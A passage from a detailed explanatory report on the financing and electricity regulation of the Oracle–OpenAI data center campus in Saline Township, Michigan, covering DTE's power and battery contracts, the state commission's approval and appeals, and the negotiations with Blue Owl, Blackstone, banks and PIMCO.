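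OpenAI's current sales would not cover its full contract with Oracle, which averages $60 billion a year. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at roughly $50 billion, rather than the $70 billion that investors had been quoting. The source is a financial blog, so the number deserves some caution, but even $70 billion would be tight because OpenAI also has to pay its staff and its other computing suppliers.

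Maxson's 36-month estimate gives a similar result. If OpenAI accounts for the same 45 percent of the revenue Oracle expects in that period, it would pay Oracle about $150 billion, or $50 billion a year, which equals all of OpenAI's revenue at the lower figure.

OpenAI does not have to pay at that rate yet. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business earned $7.4 billion from all its customers in the summer quarter, a rate of less than $30 billion a year. OpenAI's bill will grow as the new sites open, which gives its revenue time to grow too. But because payments start low, they would have to rise well above $60 billion a year for the total to reach $300 billion in five years. OpenAI would probably need at least twice its current revenue to pay that comfortably from sales.

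OpenAI could also pay with money raised from investors, as fast-growing companies often do. How long it could do so depends on its losses and cash reserves, which can't be determined from revenue alone. The comparison with sales therefore shows that the contract relies on future growth or continued funding from investors, not that OpenAI will default. Calling the contract's revenue "committed" makes it sound more certain than it is.

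### How much Oracle could absorb

Peck calls Oracle the weakest of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing businesses, because it has the lowest credit rating among them. Oracle had about $125 billion of debt at the end of August 2026. In the quarter that ended then, it spent $28.5 billion on capital projects and took in $23.1 billion from operations, a shortfall of $5.4 billion. Without prepayments from customers, the shortfall would have been almost $17 billion. Oracle also raised $20 billion that quarter by selling new shares.

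In November Oracle raised another $20 billion by selling debt and equity, then announced on November 20 that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that Oracle published the statement one minute after the US stock market closed and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. Oracle said that vendor financing, in which suppliers provide credit to their customer, was part of the plan and already in place.

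If Oracle is right, it has enough money to build what it promised OpenAI. This makes it more likely that the chips for Saline Township will arrive, and Oracle earns nothing from the data center without them. But Oracle's statement doesn't address whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle also expects to bring in more cash than it spends from the second half of fiscal 2028, and more than $30 billion a year in fiscal 2029. It could hardly reach those targets if its largest known AI contract failed.

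Oracle has an older business that doesn't depend on AI. Customers paid it $19.8 billion for software support in fiscal 2026, and that revenue has barely changed from quarter to quarter. The interest on the Saline Township bonds is about 5 percent of that sum, so Oracle could keep paying rent on this one campus without OpenAI. But it would also have to pay rent at its other Stargate sites. If those cost as much per gigawatt, rent for all five would come to at least $5 billion a year, on top of about $5.7 billion in interest on Oracle's own debt. Oracle might be able to pay both for a while, but it would also have to repay that debt, much of which it took on to build capacity for AI customers.

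## The electricity contracts, October 2025 to March 2026

On October 31, 2025, the day after the companies announced the campus, DTE Electric asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts with Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures to power it. A primary supply agreement covers 1,383 megawatts, and an energy storage agreement covers batteries with the same total capacity. DTE withdrew the application and refiled it on November 3, according to the commission's later order on the batteries, *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2026).

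No Michigan utility had ever taken on so large a customer. DTE has 2.3 million customers, according to The Ann Arbor Independent's *MPSC approves $242.2 million rate increase for DTE customers* (2026), and the campus's demand equals nearly 13 percent of DTE's peak demand. Running at full power all year, it would use about 12.1 million megawatt-hours.

DTE wanted the commission to decide ex parte, without a hearing for other parties. In a contested case, the state's attorney general, environmental groups and business customers could have examined the contracts and cross-examined DTE's witnesses. Major cases at the commission usually take about ten months, so one that began in November 2025 would have lasted until about September 2026. Related Digital wanted to start building in early 2026.

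### The minimum bill and the price of leaving

Green Chile Ventures will take service under D11, DTE's published rate for large customers, with extra obligations. The Michigan Public Service Commission compared the main ones with the usual terms:

| Term | Ordinary D11 customer | Saline Township campus |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length of contract | 5 years | 19 years |
| Minimum billing demand | 50–60% | 80% |
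| Payment for closing early | No explicit provision | Up to 10 years of minimum bills |

Green Chile can extend the supply contract by 20 years, Planet Detroit reported. Oracle's blog post gave the contract's original length as more than 17 years, possibly because it left out the period before the campus reaches full power.

Large customers pay a utility partly for the energy they use and partly for the capacity it keeps ready for them. The capacity charge is based on billing demand, measured in kilowatts. Once the full contract is in force, the minimum billing demand is 80 percent of 1,383 megawatts, or about 1,106 megawatts. If demand peaks at 1,250 megawatts in a month, DTE bills for 1,250. If Oracle has filled only half the data halls and demand peaks at 700, DTE still bills for 1,106. The MPSC's summary describes the minimum as 80 percent of contracted electricity "use", but if the campus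 were idle, the customer would probably not have to pay for fuel that DTE didn't burn.

Suppose DTE charged $10 a month for each kilowatt of billing demand. This price is invented; D11's real charges are more complicated and change over time. The minimum bill would be about $11 million a month, or $133 million a year. If the campus closed at the end of year five, 14 years of minimum bills would remain, totaling $1.86 billion. A termination payment of ten years' bills would come to $1.33 billion, leaving DTE about $530 million short. DTE could recover some of that by selling the capacity to someone else, which would be easy if other data centers were waiting for power but hard if the whole industry had collapsed.

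Ten years is the maximum, but outsiders can't check how much Green Chile would owe in a given year because DTE redacted much of the contracts before publishing them. Attorney General Dana Nessel, whose office represents utility customers, complained that the public did not know what exit fees might apply before December 2027. Those early fees matter because DTE has to spend heavily on the connection before the campus uses much power. The redactions also hide most of the terms for the battery payments.

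### An Oracle guarantee as collateral

A termination payment is worth little if the customer is bankrupt when it falls due. MPSC chair Dan Scripps said the contracts required upfront collateral. "The contract doesn't assume the customer will stay financially solvent," he said, as quoted in Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center* (2025).

The commission accepted a guarantee from a parent company as collateral. The guarantee can come from Oracle or from "another Affiliate of Customer" that DTE did not identify, according to the *Brief of Appellants* (2026) from the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club, three groups that oppose the approval. An Oracle guarantee protects DTE if Green Chile fails, but not if Oracle does. Cash or a bank's letter of credit would cover both cases.

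Six weeks earlier, the MPSC had set terms for data centers served by Consumers Energy, Michigan's other big utility. The commission required cash or a letter of credit by default. The utility could accept a parent company's guarantee only after showing that doing so was reasonable given the customer's risk and credit rating. The three groups say that DTE offered no such analysis for Oracle and that the commission's orders contain none, although two rating agencies had given Oracle negative outlooks.

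The commission replied that it had explained the differences between the cases. It had said, in part, that DTE would have to file a general data center tariff matching the Consumers terms. That tariff will protect customers against later data centers but will not apply to this one. Oracle is much bigger and better known than the hypothetical future customers in the Consumers case, which might justify accepting its guarantee. The commission did not give this reason, though it could have done so briefly.

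### Batteries and existing power plants

DTE needs enough generating capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, typically on hot summer afternoons. At other times, some of its plants are idle or running below full output. A data center uses power around the clock, so it can use that spare capacity for most of the year but also adds to peak demand. The batteries are meant to cover that added demand by charging when power is cheap and discharging when demand is high.

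Green Chile will pay for 1,383 megawatts of batteries over 15 years. DTE will own and operate the batteries to benefit its grid, while Green Chile will receive what they earn in the wholesale electricity market. The supply contract lasts about four years longer than the storage agreement, and the public documents do not make clear who would pay for storage in those years.

In March 2026 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the first three projects, which DTE expects to finish by mid-2027:

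- Fish Creek, in Montcalm County: 132 megawatts
- Cold Creek, in Branch County: 100 megawatts
- Pine River, in Gratiot County: 100 megawatts

DTE found the storage projects by asking developers to bid to supply storage that it already needed for its other customers. As a sensible precaution against giving Oracle the best deals, it assigned the best-scoring bids to those customers and then chose projects for Green Chile from the rest.

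The three projects cost an average of $14.40 per kilowatt per month, or about $57 million a year for all 332 megawatts. If the other 1,051 megawatts cost the same, Green Chile would pay roughly $240 million a year for all 1,383 megawatts, or $3.6 billion over 15 years, before subtracting its market revenue. The annual payment would be almost a quarter of the first-year interest on the campus's bonds, and Oracle owes it in addition to the rent.

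The Michigan Public Service Commission noted in *MPSC goes big on batteries, approving six energy storage contracts* (2026) that the campus's batteries would have more capacity than DTE's Blue Water Energy Center, a 1,150-megawatt gas plant and the newest in the state. This comparison makes the batteries look better than they are, because a gas plant can run for weeks, while grid batteries typically last about four hours at full output and then need recharging from another power source.

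Katie Duckworth, a lawyer at the Environmental Law & Policy Center, asked in the center's *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE’s Saline Township Data Center Power Plan* whether clean energy or fossil fuels would charge the batteries. The storage agreement does not determine which. If DTE charges the batteries from its ordinary supply, the energy source will depend on which plants are running at the time.

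### New generation and the clean energy law

DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, said in October 2025 that the Saline Township campus would not require new fossil fuel generation, but that each new large data center after it could require a new gas plant. This is partly because the campus will use spare capacity that would otherwise be available to the next customer.

Michigan's 2023 clean energy law requires utilities to match 50 percent of their retail sales with renewable energy by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035. Selling more electricity to the campus therefore obliges DTE to add renewable energy. DTE estimated that it would need 3.2 gigawatts of new solar capacity if it used solar alone, which the three groups say is more than it owns. DTE had not decided what to build or published a cost.

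The law also has an "off ramp" that lets fossil fuel plants stay open if there isn't enough capacity to meet demand. Critics worried that data centers would create that shortage. The MPSC ordered DTE to calculate, in its next long-term plan, what it would need with and without the campus. The comparison will help the commission assign the costs, but it comes too late to affect whether DTE takes on the customer.

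In 2026, DTE filed a 20-year plan to build two new gas plants and double capacity, according to Allnutt's *How data centers factor into DTE’s 20-year power plan* (2026). DTE would also stop using coal by 2032 and cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 84 percent, according to *DTE to sell non-utility Vantage for ~$3B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing. The gas plants are consistent with Harris's warning about later data centers, so they do not show that the promise about Saline Township was false.

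### The approval of December 18

Nessel and several groups asked for a contested case in November. More than 20 state lawmakers also called for a full hearing, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE’s Oracle Data Center*, and the public sent over 5,500 comments, many of them opposed. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had appointed all three commissioners, wrote in support of the contracts. Unions and business groups spoke in favor at an online hearing on December 3.

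The commission unanimously approved the contracts on December 18, seven weeks after DTE first applied. Scripps said customers would be protected even in the worst case, "if ultimately this is a bubble," according to WXYZ's *Michigan Public Service Commission approves DTE contract for Saline Township data center*.

One condition requires DTE to reduce or interrupt the campus's supply before cutting off other customers if a power shortage forces cutoffs to prevent a wider blackout. The MPSC said that Michigan had not had an involuntary cutoff caused by a lack of generating capacity since its regional power market began, so DTE may never have to use this rule. The rule would not help households that lose power when a storm brings down their line. Kathryn Haushalter, a neighbor who had just asked to join the township's lawsuit, told the commissioners that cutting off the campus would expose her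 children to exhaust from its diesel generators.

The MPSC said in its press release that it had made DTE responsible for any cost of serving the campus that DTE could not recover from Green Chile. But the order, as quoted by the three groups, makes approval conditional on the assumption that Green Chile's payments "will at least cover the costs to serve the Customer". It separately "specifically cautions" DTE that the utility, not its customers, must bear any loss if the collateral proves too small. The groups argue that this caution may be unenforceable because the commission left it out of its list of formal orders and did not require DTE to accept it.

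DTE accepted the conditions in a letter on January 15, 2026, but reworded them, promising that "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer" would cover the costs. Nessel asked the commission to reopen the case because of this letter. If DTE only has to break even in aggregate, other customers could subsidize the campus in its early years on the theory that its later payments would make up the difference.

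The commission can enforce its promise because it sets DTE's rates. It can refuse to let DTE charge other customers for the campus's unpaid bills, whether or not the caution counts as a formal condition. But commissioners would have to identify those costs and refuse to pass them on, perhaps 15 years from now, even if DTE says it needs the money. An explicit term signed by DTE would have been safer. The order also does not require a regular public comparison of what the campus pays with what it costs. DTE must report each year on whether customers have received the promised benefit, but it may file the report under seal.

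### The claimed $300 million benefit

The MPSC's main economic argument was that the campus would lower other customers' bills. A utility has large fixed costs, such as power plants and wires, that it must recover however much electricity it sells. Suppose ten equal customers share fixed costs of $1,000 a month, so each pays $100. An eleventh customer of the same size joins and adds $50 of new fixed costs. Each now pays about $95. If the newcomer adds $150 instead, each pays about $105. A new customer therefore lowers the others' bills only if it pays more toward fixed costs than it adds to them.

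DTE calculated a net benefit to other customers of about $300 million. The MPSC's announcement does not give a period for this figure. According to the three groups' brief, DTE testified that the benefit would start near zero in 2026, reach almost $300 million in 2029 and fall from 2030. The $300 million therefore seems to be the benefit in the best single year, not a total or a typical year. It would be about $130 each if divided equally among 2.3 million customers, but DTE would not divide it equally because large businesses use far more power than households.

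DTE did publish some of the costs on the other side:

| Item | Construction cost | Added to customers' charges at first |
|---|---|---|
| Substation for the campus | $300 million | $35 million a year |
| Transmission upgrades | $200 million | $30 million a year |

The property owner is advancing $40 million toward the substation, which is probably the deposit that the developers' lawyer mentioned in the Haushalter case. DTE plans to recover the other $260 million from all its customers, including the campus. That leaves a total of $460 million in upfront costs, which is consistent with the "nearly $500 million" that critics cite in Davidson (2026).

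These connection costs would not cancel a benefit of $300 million a year. DTE said it had already accounted for the transmission upgrades, and the annual charges fall as the equipment ages. The costs DTE did not publish matter more. It will have to buy more fuel and wholesale power and pay for the extra renewable energy. A large new load can also push up the market price of the power DTE buys for everyone.

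The renewable energy figures are one reason to doubt the $300 million figure. One DTE witness estimated that the campus would require 3.2 gigawatts of solar capacity, but the model behind the $300 million assumed only about 1.8 gigawatts. There may be a good explanation for the difference, such as wind power or renewable energy that DTE already had. If not, the model leaves out the cost of about 1.4 gigawatts of solar. In a contested case, a lawyer could have questioned DTE's witness about this under oath.

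DTE said households would benefit once the campus reached full load, but Green Chile may delay full load by a year. By DTE's figures, the campus would add almost $40 million to other customers' delivery charges in the first year. If DTE raises those charges before the campus is paying for much power, customers could lose money at first, even if they save money overall.

Scripps said the commission had reviewed all the redacted material. Its staff examined the complete contracts and DTE's model, but only through a read-only website under a nondisclosure agreement. Analysts normally work with such a model in its original software, where they can follow the formulas and change the assumptions. The commission said in its order that DTE had made two cost studies public. According to the three groups, DTE had published only the results of one study, as a PDF without the assumptions or calculations.

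The general argument for a benefit is sound, because a customer that pays for 80 percent of its contracted capacity for 19 years can contribute a lot to fixed costs. But the $300 million benefit is DTE's estimate. The commission's staff checked it under restrictive conditions, and nobody else could test it. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE’s Application* (2025), Nessel said that without the full contract it was "impossible to verify any of these claims today".

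### Whether the law required a hearing

Michigan law lets the MPSC approve a change in rates without a hearing if it "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to the utility's customers. The commission found that the contracts met this test. It said it often approved special contracts this way, citing Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan. None of those contracts was for a customer as large as the campus, and the commission acknowledged that the size was unprecedented.

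In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026), Nessel argues that the exception does not apply because it covers only an "alteration or amendment in rates or rate schedules", and DTE had said its application was neither. If she is right, the commission could not have used the exception even if the campus were certain to save everyone money.

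The best evidence against the commission's finding comes from DTE's own study, in which delivery charges rise and generation charges fall by more. Some Michigan businesses buy their electricity from other suppliers and pay DTE only to deliver it, so they would pay the increase and get none of the savings. An association of large business customers pointed this out before the vote. The law refers to an increase for "its customers", which include these businesses.

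The commission relied on a 1997 Michigan Court of Appeals decision about a discount that Consumers Energy gave the drug company Upjohn. The court held that approving a contract did not in itself raise anyone's rates, because the utility would need a separate hearing before charging other customers for the lost revenue. By that reasoning, DTE can spend $260 million on a substation without increasing the cost of service until a later rate case. Commissioner Shaquila Myers called future rate cases the "appropriate forum" for deciding which costs belong to data centers.

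The three groups argue that the Upjohn case was different because a future increase was only a possibility, whereas DTE has said that it will recover its investment from all customers. They also point out that the court in 1997 deferred to the commission's reading of the law. In 2008 the Michigan Supreme Court told judges to stop giving agencies that kind of deference. This makes the 1997 decision vulnerable, but it remains a published precedent. The groups have asked the appeals court to say that it disagrees with the decision if it considers itself bound by it, which could lead a larger panel to reconsider it.

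To approve the contracts without a hearing, the commission had to find that they would not raise other customers' costs. But its legal argument would allow approval even if the contracts would probably lead to a request for higher rates later. That argument gives households much less reassurance about their bills in 2030 than Scripps's public statements do.

### The refusal to rehear and the appeal

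In January 2026, Nessel, the three groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association asked the commission to reconsider. The commission refused on March 27, saying that the petitioners had no standing because they were not parties to the case, and that they had identified no error or new evidence that would justify a rehearing.

The argument about standing is circular, because the petitioners had tried to become parties in November and the commission had kept them out by deciding the case ex parte. They also asked how the commission would enforce its conditions, a question they could not have raised earlier because the conditions first appeared in the December order. The commission replied that the allocation of costs had been "front and center" from the start.

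The same day, it approved the first 332 megawatts of batteries, again without a contested case. It reasoned that Green Chile would pay for them, so other customers' costs would not rise. But it left approval of any method for recovering the costs to a future rate case.

Nessel appealed both decisions to the Michigan Court of Appeals on April 17, a week before Related Digital announced the $16 billion financing. The environmental groups and the renewable energy association also appealed. In August Nessel filed a brief asking the court to cancel the approval of the supply and storage contracts and order a contested case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

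A victory for Nessel would not necessarily stop the campus. The commission could hold the hearing and approve the contracts again, perhaps with better collateral or fewer redactions. But the longer the case takes, the harder it will be for the commission to refuse the campus electricity, because more of it will already be built.

### Rates and data centers since the approval

DTE's rates have risen since the approval, but there is no good evidence that the campus caused the increase. In February 2026 the Michigan Public Service Commission allowed DTE to collect another $242.2 million a year, which added an average of $4.23 a month to household bills. The commission said the money was for upgrading the local grid and trimming trees (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026). DTE then requested a further $474 million. In August Nessel asked the commission to cut that by 71 percent, to about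 $137 million (White, 2026, *AG Nessel asks MPSC to cut DTE's proposed $474 million rate hike*).

DTE presents data centers as a way to keep rates stable. In November it announced that their growth "delivers unprecedented customer affordability benefits" (DTE Energy, 2026). The campus was still under construction, so it was too early to test that claim against what Green Chile pays.

The MPSC has also approved DTE's contracts for a one-gigawatt Google data center in Van Buren Township (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). Nessel asked for a rehearing of that decision as well (The Alpena News, 2026, *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts*).

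## The search for investors, autumn 2025 to April 2026

When the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the electricity contracts on December 18, 2025, no investor had signed a deal to pay for the campus. Related Digital announced its financing four months later. Almost everything known about the negotiations comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters, Axios or the Financial Times. The companies said little publicly except that everything was going to plan.

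### Blue Owl's exit

Oracle's main partner for its largest data centers had been the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl invested about $3 billion of equity and borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan, according to the Financial Times' *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo after Blue Owl funding talks* (2025). Oracle's rent under a 15-year lease will repay the loan. A person close to the deal said Blue Owl was aiming for a return as high as 25 percent.

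On December 17 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back the Saline Township campus. The firm would probably have arranged up to $10 billion of financing and made a large equity investment, but three people familiar with the matter said talks had stalled.

People close to the deal said lenders had become nervous about AI spending and Oracle's debt, and wanted stricter lease and debt terms. That made the project less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier ones. The firm also feared delays at the site, which was reasonable in mid-December because Kathryn Haushalter had just asked the court to throw out the township's settlement and the state had not yet approved the power contracts. According to Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion* (2025), a source told Reuters that a key issue was the leases, which Blue Owl considered less favorable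 than those it had helped structure for other Oracle projects.

Small changes in debt terms have a large effect on an equity investor's return. With $3 billion of equity and $10 billion of debt, as in Abilene, each extra percentage point of interest costs the owner $100 million a year, which lowers its annual return by more than three percentage points.

Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl was not part of the deal but gave a different reason, saying that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" (Bloomberg, *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track*, 2025). Related Digital's spokesperson, Natalie Ravitz, said in an email that it was "unequivocally false" that Blue Owl had withdrawn (Axios, *Data center project in Saline hits financing snag*, 2025). She said the developer had begun preparing the site and expected full construction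 to start in the first quarter of 2026 (Carmody, *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*, 2025). Blue Owl declined to comment.

The two versions conflict less than Ravitz's wording suggests. If Blue Owl disliked the terms, it might have made a worse offer, and Related Digital might then have preferred another bidder. Blackstone did become the equity partner, which supports the companies' version. But the Financial Times, Reuters and Axios all had sources who said Blue Owl objected to the terms, though their sources may have overlapped. Related Digital's "equity partner of choice" also had not signed anything yet.

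Oracle's shares fell 5.4 percent that day. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist who had warned of an AI bubble, saw "a broader repricing of risk", as quoted in Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025). A week earlier, Oracle had disclosed that its lease commitments had grown from $100 billion to $248 billion in three months. Those leases had not yet begun, according to PE Insights' *Blackstone weighs debt backing for Oracle-linked Michigan data centre*.

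The news also pushed down the price of Oracle's own bonds. Those maturing in 2045 yielded 6.8 percent, according to BondbloX. Anyone considering a 20-year investment in the campus could buy those bonds instead, so they had little reason to accept a lower return from an unbuilt data center that depended on Oracle's rent.

### Blackstone's smaller commitment

Blackstone had paused its talks even earlier, after the township refused the rezoning, and resumed them after the settlement, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The court's consent judgment came only five weeks after the refusal, so the zoning dispute accounts for a small part of the delay.

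In January 2026 Blackstone was considering lending to the project as well as providing equity, even though other investors had balked at the risks, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026). Bank of America was trying to raise an initial $14 billion of debt. Some potential investors doubted that the original terms still made sense, because Oracle's share price had fallen and the cost of insuring its debt against default had jumped, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the same report. Bank of America, Oracle and Related Digital all said the financing was progressing as planned.

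Bisnow reported that Blackstone eventually put in about $2 billion, half of what it had first considered. Both figures come from Bloomberg, not from a public statement by Blackstone.

It is unclear how much of the original $4 billion would have been equity. If all of it was, the cut removed $2 billion that would have absorbed losses before the lenders lost anything. But Bank of America was already seeking $14 billion of debt in January, and a $16 billion campus with that much debt needs only $2 billion of equity. The other $2 billion may therefore have been the loan that Blackstone was considering. In that case, the owners' equity did not shrink, and Bank of America only had to find another lender.

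### The lenders' objection to the lease

Lenders thought Oracle's first lease terms did not guarantee enough income. They demanded that Oracle pay even if it did not use all the site's capacity, according to Bisnow, citing Bloomberg.

The original lease is not public, so it is hard to know how much rent Oracle could have avoided. A modest amount would have mattered, because even in the final deal the issuer can lose only about 12 percent of its expected cash before it misses a payment. If Oracle could have stopped paying for one of the three data halls, the rent might have fallen by a third, and the issuer could not have paid its lenders in full.

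The demand also meant that Oracle, not the lenders, would bear the cost if OpenAI needed less computing than planned and a hall stood empty.

A person familiar with Oracle's deals told the Financial Times that the company faced tougher lease terms than Amazon and Microsoft did. The person said lenders and data center operators preferred a tenant with more experience and "a less speculative project pipeline".

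### Banks with too much Oracle debt

Bank of America originally structured the debt as a construction loan, Bisnow reported. For projects this large, banks typically make such a loan together and then sell much of it to other lenders and investors. Until they sell it, the loan counts against their internal limits on lending to one company or industry, and regulators require them to hold capital against it. A bank may therefore have to sell part of one loan before it can make the next.

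In early 2026, banks were still trying to sell two loans for other Oracle sites. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had led a $38 billion loan for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. About 20 banks had lent $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). A banker familiar with Oracle's financing said the banks had already approached practically every lender in the business and had to sell these loans to keep lending, according to Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer"* (2026).

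All the loans rely on rent from Oracle, so having different owners for the campuses did not allow the banks to lend more. A bank that had lent $1 billion in Texas and $1 billion in New Mexico already had $2 billion depending on one tenant, and a Michigan loan would have added to that.

To attract new buyers, banks had the loans rated before the data centers were finished. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, which made them easier to sell to insurers and pension funds. But some investors held back because they expected loans for newer Oracle projects to pay more, Wallstreetcn reported. The Michigan loan was presumably one of those they were waiting for, so the prospect of it may have made the earlier loans harder to sell.

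Morgan Stanley considered another solution, a significant risk transfer, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to cover some of the losses if borrowers default. Its talks about one for a portfolio of AI infrastructure loans were still preliminary in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank SMBC were also exploring ways to pass on data center debt, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026).

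The banks eventually found buyers for most of the larger loan. One person familiar with the sale called it successful overall but acknowledged that investors had become wary of Oracle, according to a press report excerpted in Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*. The lenders later had less than $1 billion of the $38 billion left to sell, according to AllMind's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan*. The loans seem to have been slow to sell, and the Michigan campus needed money while the banks were still selling them.

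### What TD Cowen found in January

The investment bank TD Cowen wrote in a research note on January 26 that US banks had pulled back from Oracle-linked projects and that developers that leased to Oracle were struggling to get financing, Capacity reported.

Borrowing had also become more expensive. The Oracle-linked loans then on the market paid 2.5 percentage points more than SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. Loans for newer projects, which banks had not yet sold, paid 3 to 4.5 points more than SOFR, according to Wallstreetcn.

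Bisnow probably misread the top of that range when it described it as 450 basis points "above the standard rates for such projects", because 450 basis points is the whole spread over SOFR. Loans for the newer projects cost 50 to 200 basis points more than those already on the market. On $14 billion of debt, that would add $70 million to $280 million a year in interest. TD Cowen pointed out that the spreads had reached levels typical of borrowers without an investment-grade rating.

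Bond investors were still willing to lend to Oracle itself when the banks that make construction loans had little room left to lend more. On February 1, the company said it would raise about $25 billion of equity in 2026, as well as new debt. The next day, its $25 billion bond sale drew record demand, although its debt had been trading like junk bonds for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). The buyers were lending directly to Oracle, which is safer than lending to the owner of an unfinished campus.

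### Short loans and long bonds

By then PIMCO had proposed a bond deal. In late 2025 its chief investment officer, Dan Ivascyn, was willing to make PIMCO the anchor investor, the early buyer whose large share gives it influence over the terms. He wanted bonds that lasted as long as Oracle's lease and paid a higher yield, according to people familiar with the discussions, cited in a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. Bank of America and Related Digital wanted shorter, cheaper debt and the right to repay it early, known as a call option.

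The grocery warehouse from the first section shows why they disagreed. Its owner borrowed $80 million for 20 years at 6 percent and pays about $7 million a year from $8.4 million of rent. Suppose a bank had instead offered a five-year loan at 5 percent, with payments low enough to take 20 years to clear the debt. The owner would pay $6.4 million a year and save about $2.8 million over the five years. But it would still owe $66.6 million when the loan ended, and would have to borrow that again for the remaining 15 years:

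| New interest rate | Yearly payment | Left from the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $6.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 8% | $7.8 million | $0.6 million |
| 10% | $8.8 million | Shortfall of $0.4 million |

At 10 percent, the owner could default even if the grocery chain had paid its rent on time every month. The five-year lender would also have a problem, because it depends on someone else making the next loan. With a 20-year bond, the rent can repay the whole debt without a new loan.

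A developer might still sensibly choose the short loan. Construction is the riskiest stage, so new lenders may charge less once the building is finished and the tenant has moved in. With the long bond, the owner keeps paying for the construction risk for 20 years, unless a call option allows early repayment.

That option benefits the owner at the bondholders' expense. If interest rates fell to 4 percent after five years, the warehouse owner could repay its 6 percent bonds with a cheaper loan and save about $0.9 million a year. The bondholders would get their money back when they could no longer earn 6 percent elsewhere. They may therefore ask for a higher yield, a fee for early repayment, or a period when the borrower can't repay early.

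PIMCO got the long maturity it wanted, with bonds that run until 2045. It agreed to let the issuer repay early, but on terms that would protect its returns, Advisor Perspectives reported. The sponsors accepted more expensive debt but avoided having to refinance $14 billion within a few years, possibly while Oracle's other landlords were trying to do the same. PIMCO also avoided that refinancing risk, but it took on two decades of exposure to Oracle.

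### Why PIMCO became the anchor investor

Bank of America first explored other investors' interest in shorter-term debt. Months later it went back to PIMCO, willing to do the deal on the fund manager's terms, according to the same unnamed people.

PIMCO's talks became public on April 7, in Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). The next day, Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Pimco to Provide $14bn for Oracle Michigan Data Center Project* that they were still at an early stage. The bonds priced on April 24, according to Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong's *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*. Seventeen days is very little time to negotiate a $14 billion deal from scratch, so it is more believable that PIMCO had offered similar terms months before. Investors were still pushing for a higher yield on the last day, according to Newsquawk's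 *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield on USD 14bln of Oracle* (2026).

The Next Web attributes PIMCO's role to the retreat of US banks, which it says were unwilling to anchor the deal. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that PIMCO used its size to get terms it had wanted all along. The banks' retreat probably explains why Bank of America accepted Ivascyn's terms. If other banks had had room to lend another $14 billion, the sponsors could have taken the cheaper loan they preferred. But the retreat does not fully explain PIMCO's interest, since Ivascyn was willing to invest before TD Cowen published its note.

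Four banks placed the project's bonds, though they were apparently unwilling to keep much of the debt themselves, so it is an exaggeration to say that the banks abandoned the project.

The story that PIMCO dictated terms makes PIMCO look good, and nobody involved has confirmed the details. PIMCO, Bank of America, Oracle and Blackstone declined to comment on it to Bloomberg, and Related did not respond. However, the companies' announcement confirms that the sponsors got what Blackstone called "fixed-rate, long term debt financing anchored by PIMCO-managed funds". PIMCO's president, Christian Stracke, said in an interview that the firm takes a leading role only "where we can structure the deals and drive the terms". Its chief executive, Manny Roman, said "we flexed our size", but he may have been talking about a Meta data center in Louisiana.

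PIMCO had helped lead a $29 billion financing for that data center in 2025, together with Blue Owl. Meta agreed to reimburse investors for some losses if the data center had lost too much value when Meta left early or did not renew its lease. PIMCO had therefore recently obtained special protection in return for a very large investment. It could also wait, whereas Related Digital, which had been the side better able to sustain a long fight in the zoning dispute, now had a campus to build and a tenant expecting it on time.

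In exchange for its influence, PIMCO took on a very concentrated investment, reportedly about $10 billion. Advisor Perspectives reported that the firm would need banks' help to reduce that holding because it has no broker-dealer license. Ivascyn had said AI infrastructure was "not a sector where we want to be overweight", meaning he did not want PIMCO to own more than its normal share.

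## The terms agreed in April 2026

The issuer sold $14 billion of senior secured notes that pay 7.5 percent interest and mature in 2045. PIMCO's funds bought about $10 billion of them and other investors took the rest, according to Barbuscia and colleagues. With the sponsors' equity, the total comes to about $16.3 billion:

| Source of the money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
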